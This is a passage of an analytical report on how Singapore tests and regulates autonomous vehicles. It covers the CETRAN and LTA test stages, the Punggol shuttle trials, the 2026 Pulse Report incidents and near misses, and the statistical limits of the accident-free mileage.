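Delivery robots and other AVs on footpaths and cycling paths take a separate test. The Active Mobility Act bans them from public paths, so each operator needs an exemption from the transport minister. The LTA requests the exemption only after the vehicle has passed a test called T1, which CETRAN derived from M1. The whole process takes about 12 weeks, according to the LTA's *Application Form for the Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) on Public Paths*.

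The form requires the vehicle to keep left, hold its programmed path and deal safely with obstacles. Its operator must have at least two ways to stop it, one of them a physical emergency button on the vehicle. If the remote control loses its connection, the vehicle must stop, or the operator must receive an immediate warning and be able to regain control. A vehicle less than 75 cm high should carry a flag or similar marker so that people can see it. Once a vehicle passes, the LTA limits its speed to 5 km/h without passengers and 10 km/h with them. A safety operator must stay close by or, if there are passengers, on board.

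De Boer's slides also describe T2, a test for unsupervised trials on paths. CETRAN was to derive it from M3 and have it ready by mid-2024. The LTA does not mention T2 in its guide and asks companies to write in for details of the path assessments.

The detailed T1 requirements are in a separate document. Applicants must promise to protect any test requirements that the LTA marks as confidential, and a breach can be an offence under the Official Secrets Act, punishable by up to two years in prison. Because applicants have to know the requirements, this secrecy mainly withholds them from outside researchers and the public, though it may also stop developers from tuning a vehicle to the test.

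### ComfortDelGro's shuttles in Punggol

The Singapore transport group ComfortDelGro took about half a year to go from the track test to public rides. In December 2025 it announced that its first batch of AVs had passed M1 and that the LTA had approved trials on public roads. TechNode Global reported that the trials would use five shuttles, each with five seats, in Punggol, a district in the north-east. The driving technology comes from the Chinese company Pony.ai.

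Invited passengers began riding in April 2026. Wong (2026) reported in *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol* that the service opened to everyone on 22 June, and that passengers book free rides through ComfortDelGro's Zig app or the BookingSG website. Xinhua's *Autonomous shuttle trial service launched in Singapore* describes designated routes between homes, transport hubs and local amenities.

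Under the rule Siow described to Parliament, the shuttles should have met the first stage of the readiness assessment before they carried passengers. If that rule covered invited riders too, the shuttles would have met it by April, about four months after the M1 announcement. The dates of their demonstration, document review and readiness assessment are not known, nor is the distance they drove without intervention. Opening the service to the public did not in itself mean that the LTA had cleared the shuttles to run without an operator.

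### The law behind the tests

All the road tests take place under a regulatory sandbox, a temporary set of flexible rules for trying out new technology. HSF Kramer (2025), a law firm, traces it to the 2017 amendments to the Road Traffic Act and to detailed rules from the same year. A company must apply to the LTA to use AVs on public roads. Under the *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017*, the LTA decides the form of a trial application and can demand any information it needs for a decision. This helps explain how the LTA could add a second track and a readiness assessment without a new act of Parliament. De Boer lists this freedom as an advantage of the sandbox, along with the chance to tailor requirements to one vehicle and to try out rules before they become permanent law.

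The government now wants a permanent framework. The Ministry of Transport opened a public consultation on 4 May 2026 and promised legislation that would draw on lessons from the sandbox and on practice abroad (*Launch of Public Consultation on Singapore's Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). On 7 October, Berita Harian reported that the government aimed to introduce the bill in 2027 (*Kenderaan Berautonomi*, 2026).

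One issue in the consultation was whether to license the companies that supply the driving technology. In its June response, the Singapore Academy of Law (2026) urged caution about such licensing. It also discussed the country's rules for critical information infrastructure as a possible model and called for more discussion of where companies must keep their data. In Punggol, for example, ComfortDelGro runs the service but Pony.ai supplies the technology. If Pony.ai needed its own licence, someone would have to examine its engineering processes as well as the shuttles.

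Outside assessors such as TÜV SÜD could do that work, but a licensing scheme would not by itself give it to them. The LTA could ask CETRAN to do it, or require a report from a commercial company. Its power to demand information probably already lets it ask for such a report. The 2021 revision of TR 68 also includes an independent third-party assessment of cybersecurity, according to the LTA's announcement at the time. A new law could go further and specify who is qualified to make these assessments and whether the LTA may rely on them in place of CETRAN's own.

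## What does the road record say about the tests?

Singapore's approved AVs drove about 189,300 km and gave 35,600 passenger rides in the first nine months of 2026 without injuring anyone, according to the LTA's first *Autonomous Vehicle Pulse Report*, published on 4 December. The report also describes seven incidents between July and 3 December, including a near miss with a girl at a pedestrian crossing. The distance is too short to show that the vehicles are as safe as human drivers. The incidents are better evidence about the tests, because every AV has to pass an assessment before it goes onto public roads.

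### The first Pulse Report

Siow, by then transport minister, announced in early November that the LTA would publish figures on AVs every quarter. The first set covers vehicles on trial on public roads under the sandbox, and the next is due by February 2027, according to *Singapore AVs log 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (Wong, 2026). Shuttles from Grab, a ride-hailing company that works with the Chinese developer WeRide, covered 123,000 km. ComfortDelGro's covered 54,500 km, and WeRide's own covered 3,500 km.

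The 24 passenger vehicles account for nearly all the driving. Xinhua reported that the six logistics and utility vehicles covered only about 5,700 km and had no incidents. Use is growing quickly. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *陆交局发首份自驾车季度报告 今年来七起事故未造成人员伤亡* (2026), the fleet gave 23,000 rides and drove 98,700 km in the third quarter, more than the distance it drove in the first two quarters combined.

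### Seven incidents, or none?

All seven incidents involved passenger AVs. The table follows the account in Lianhe Zaobao's *今年最后一季四起自驾车事故仍在调查 部分路口暂停测试* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Operator | What happened | Finding or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September (two incidents) | – | A car hit an AV from behind | AV not at fault |
| 13 August | Grab | An AV braked at a green light, and two vehicles behind it had to brake | Possible breach of traffic rules, still under investigation |
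| 31 October | ComfortDelGro | An AV entered a yellow box while the light was red | Breach of traffic rules; ComfortDelGro updated its software |
| 5 November | Grab | An AV turning left nearly hit a girl | Grab paused tests at similar junctions |
| 5 November | ComfortDelGro | An AV making a U-turn nearly hit a car | ComfortDelGro paused tests of this U-turn |
| 6 November | ComfortDelGro | One AV changed two lanes in quick succession, and another broke off a lane change | ComfortDelGro is reviewing both |

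*Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (Lim, 2026) reported that the authorities considered two of the seven incidents to be breaches of traffic rules. These were evidently the yellow-box entry and the braking at a green light, although Lianhe Zaobao describes the braking as only a possible breach.

Wong's headline calls the rides "accident-free", while Lim's counts seven incidents. They differ mainly because Wong's figure stops at the end of September, before four of the seven incidents. But the two rear-end collisions happened within that period, and most people would call them accidents. "Accident-free" is therefore accurate only in a narrower sense, such as no injuries or no accidents in which an AV was at fault.

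An earlier collision also occurred within the nine months, on 17 January, when a ComfortDelGro AV on a road test hit a divider in Punggol. The LTA (2026) said after a review that the vehicle had detected an object that was not on the road and had moved into the next lane as a precaution. The safety operator saw no obvious reason for the move and took over, but could not complete the manoeuvre in time. A simulation indicated that the AV would probably have completed it safely without the intervention.

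The LTA stopped ComfortDelGro's autonomous driving in Punggol until 30 January, and the two reviewed when operators should intervene and how control should pass between vehicle and human. A person was steering at the end, so the collision was not strictly a failure of the automation, but the vehicle's behaviour had confused the trained operator whose job was to understand it. Operators also have to adapt to unfamiliar vehicles. CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) mentions that they have to learn left-hand drive, whereas drivers in Singapore normally sit on the right.

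### The near misses of 5 November

At about 8.11 am on 5 November, a Grab AV was testing a new route in Punggol for a planned on-demand service. According to the LTA's preliminary account, reported in *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026), a girl and a woand stood still near a crossing for some time. The traffic light turned green and the AV began to turn left, the tight turn in Singapore, across the path of pedestrians on the near side. The AV had detected both pedestrians and was tracking them.

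When the girl began to cross, the AV braked and steered to the right. The safety operator then took control, kept braking and steered further away from her. A video shows that the pedestrians also had a green light. In it, the girl stops as the vehicle passes in front of her, and the woman pulls her back.

The LTA told Grab to pause testing at such junctions until it had finished investigating, and Grab's pause covers all similar junctions with traffic lights and pedestrian crossings. The LTA also said it would review whether AVs should respond differently, and reminded pedestrians to wait until oncoming traffic had stopped completely. AsiaOne's headline, *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026), put the responsibility on the vehicle instead.

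If the preliminary data are right, the AV's sensors worked. The weakness was more likely in predicting that a waiting child might step out, or in how cautiously the vehicle approached her. A careful driver would have slowed before she moved. De Boer used early, gentle braking to illustrate how M2 differs from M1, so Singapore's tests already include this skill. It is not known whether Grab's vehicles took M2, which AVs with a strong record abroad can skip.

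The operator's takeover makes the vehicle's own performance harder to judge. According to Lianhe Zaobao's summary of the Pulse Report, the operator intervened at almost the same moment as the AV reacted. On its own, the AV might have avoided the girl or passed much closer to her. A simulation like the one for the January collision could help settle this, but no result from one is known.

About two hours later, a ComfortDelGro AV had a near miss while making a U-turn on another planned on-demand route in Punggol. Lianhe Zaobao's *榜鹅同日再现险情 康福德高自驾车U转险撞直行车* (2026) describes a video in which the AV appears to cross a give-way line without stopping. A driver going straight in the second lane slows down, but the AV keeps turning, and both vehicles then stop. The LTA told ComfortDelGro to stop making U-turns at that junction until a review was complete.

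The Pulse Report's version sounds milder. The AV had detected the approaching car, which sped up slightly. Both vehicles then slowed, and the AV let the car pass before completing its turn. Both accounts could be true if the AV gave way only after it had entered the road. To check this, an investigator would need to compare when the AV detected the car, predicted its path and began to brake.

### Reactions in Punggol

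According to CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026), the near misses worried parents of young children in particular, but residents were open to the trials continuing. More videos appeared in the following days. Lianhe Zaobao's *绿灯急刹、违规停在黄格子 自驾车安全隐忧受关注* (2026) describes the Grab AV on 13 August stopping at an empty crossing despite a green light, then driving on. Another video shows the ComfortDelGro AV on 31 October standing in the yellow box for at least ten seconds. Drivers may not enter such a box unless they can leave it without stopping.

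Online commenters said they had seen AVs brake suddenly before. They also asked who would be liable for an accident, and how fines and demerit points would apply to a self-driving vehicle.

The Pulse Report's own survey is much more favourable. Of 2,330 passengers whom the LTA surveyed in the third quarter, 98% felt safe on board and 98% would recommend the service, which they rated 4.8 out of five on average. These passengers had chosen to ride, and the LTA surveyed them before the November incidents. Pedestrians and other drivers face much of the risk without choosing it, so a survey of passengers is a poor guide to public acceptance, which is one of the LTA's criteria for deployment.

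The LTA says testing on real roads remains crucial. After the January collision, it argued that a vehicle needs a familiarisation phase without passengers so that it can adapt to local roads and its operators can learn how it behaves. Siow (2026) gave Parliament the same reason in *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol*.

The November near misses partly support this argument. Both happened while operators were testing new routes, and the LTA was able to restrict the manoeuvres before those routes opened to passengers. But a familiarisation phase protects passengers better than it protects a child at a crossing. Engineers can use a dummy on a closed track to simulate a pedestrian stepping out in front of a turning vehicle. After 5 November, there is a good case for requiring an AV to pass several versions of that test before making such turns in public.

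### What 189,300 km can prove

The "rule of three", which gives an upper bound on a vehicle's intervention rate after a drive without any interventions, also works for injuries. If injuries occur independently and at a constant rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in *d* kilometres is e^(−rd). This chance falls to 5% when *rd* is about 3, so after *d* kilometres without an injury, the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*d* per kilometre.

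For 189,300 km, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 16 injury events per million kilometres, or one every 63,000 km. The AVs' true rate could be far lower, even close to zero. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would cover 63,000 km in just over four years, and most drivers do not injure someone that often. The record is therefore compatible with AVs being much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous.

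Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers on the same streets caused one injury event per million kilometres. The AVs would need to drive about three million kilometres without an injury to show that their rate was no higher. At their third-quarter pace, that would take seven to eight years. A fair comparison would need a real figure for human drivers on similar urban roads, since a national average also includes expressways and other conditions the shuttles do not face.

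The bound also relies on generous assumptions. It treats the whole fleet as one driver, although Grab and ComfortDelGro use different technology. ComfortDelGro's 54,500 km alone gives an upper bound of about 55 injury events per million kilometres, and Grab's 123,000 km alone gives about 24. Software updates and new routes may also raise or lower the rate over time.

More importantly, the AVs had safety operators on board, so the figures reflect a vehicle and a human working together. The injury rate of a driverless vehicle could be higher. In January, however, the operator's intervention seems to have led to the collision, so operators do not always reduce risk. The number of times operators took over would show how much the vehicles depended on them, but no such count is known for the nine months.

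Dividing the seven incidents by 189,300 km would not give a valid incident rate, because the two figures cover different periods. The distance covers January to September, while the incidents run from July to 3 December. Four of the seven happened after September, and the January collision is not among them. In the fourth quarter, ComfortDelGro had three incidents and Grab had one, but these two main operators cannot be compared for that quarter until the LTA publishes their distances.

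The third quarter is the only period with both an incident count and a distance. Its three incidents in 98,700 km amount to about 30 per million kilometres, but with so few events the 95% range runs from about 6 to 89. The incidents include both collisions that other drivers caused and an AV's unexplained braking. The rate also depends on what people notice and report. The August video circulated in November, after the near misses had drawn attention to AVs, and similar events that no camera recorded may never have become public.

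### Looking inside the vehicle

In 2024, de Boer wanted examiners to check a developer's data and processes as well as the vehicle, partly because of cybersecurity and machine learning. A vehicle can drive perfectly on a test track and still have a security flaw that an attacker could use later. A machine-learning system learns much of its behaviour from examples, so there may be no written rule for an examiner to read, and success in one situation does not guarantee success in a slightly different one.

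The incidents support the part of his argument that concerns driving. The most useful fact about the Grab near miss is that the AV had detected and tracked the girl, which investigators could learn only from its data. The video of the August braking, filmed from the car behind, shows even less of the cause. The vehicle was being used to train a safety operator, and the video could not show whether a person or the software had braked. If it was the software, the logs might show a false detection or a mistaken prediction, which would need different repairs.

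The yellow-box incident shows why assessors need to check a company's processes. ComfortDelGro responded with a software update, and the LTA is reviewing with the company whether it worked. An update can also change behaviour that passed earlier tests. An assessor would need to know what the company changed, which tests it repeated and who approved the release. Otherwise, the assessor would have to repeat the whole driving test or trust the company.

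Other parts of the record suggest better physical tests. Yellow boxes and giving way during a U-turn are obvious things to test because they are easy to reproduce and most foreign vehicles have not encountered them. None of the seven descriptions mentions a cyberattack, so the incidents neither support nor weaken his argument about cybersecurity. The lack of known attacks during a small trial is little reassurance, since an attacker may wait until there are more vehicles to target.

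For checks of this type, an assessor would need not only a track and a team of examiners but also the original sensor recordings and decision logs, accurately timestamped, rather than just the developer's summary of them. The assessor would also need engineers who could replay an incident and vary it, for example by having the girl step out half a second earlier or by removing the operator's intervention.

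For machine learning, the assessor would examine whether the developer's data included enough yellow boxes, tropical downpours and children at crossings, and how the system performed on cases the developer had not used in training. For cybersecurity, the assessor would need access to the software's design and permission to attack a test vehicle. The revised TR 68 already includes independent third-party assessment of cybersecurity. The assessor would also have to examine how safety operators train, because the January collision began with a miscommunication between a person and a machine.

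Access to the driving technology may be harder to arrange than expertise, because WeRide and Pony.ai, which supply it, have commercial reasons to protect it. The LTA can demand information before it authorises a trial and, as Lianhe Zaobao noted after the near misses, can suspend or revoke an operator's permission. These powers put it in a strong position to require access for an assessor. The assessor would still need enough specialists to understand the material and enough independence to recommend stopping a popular service.
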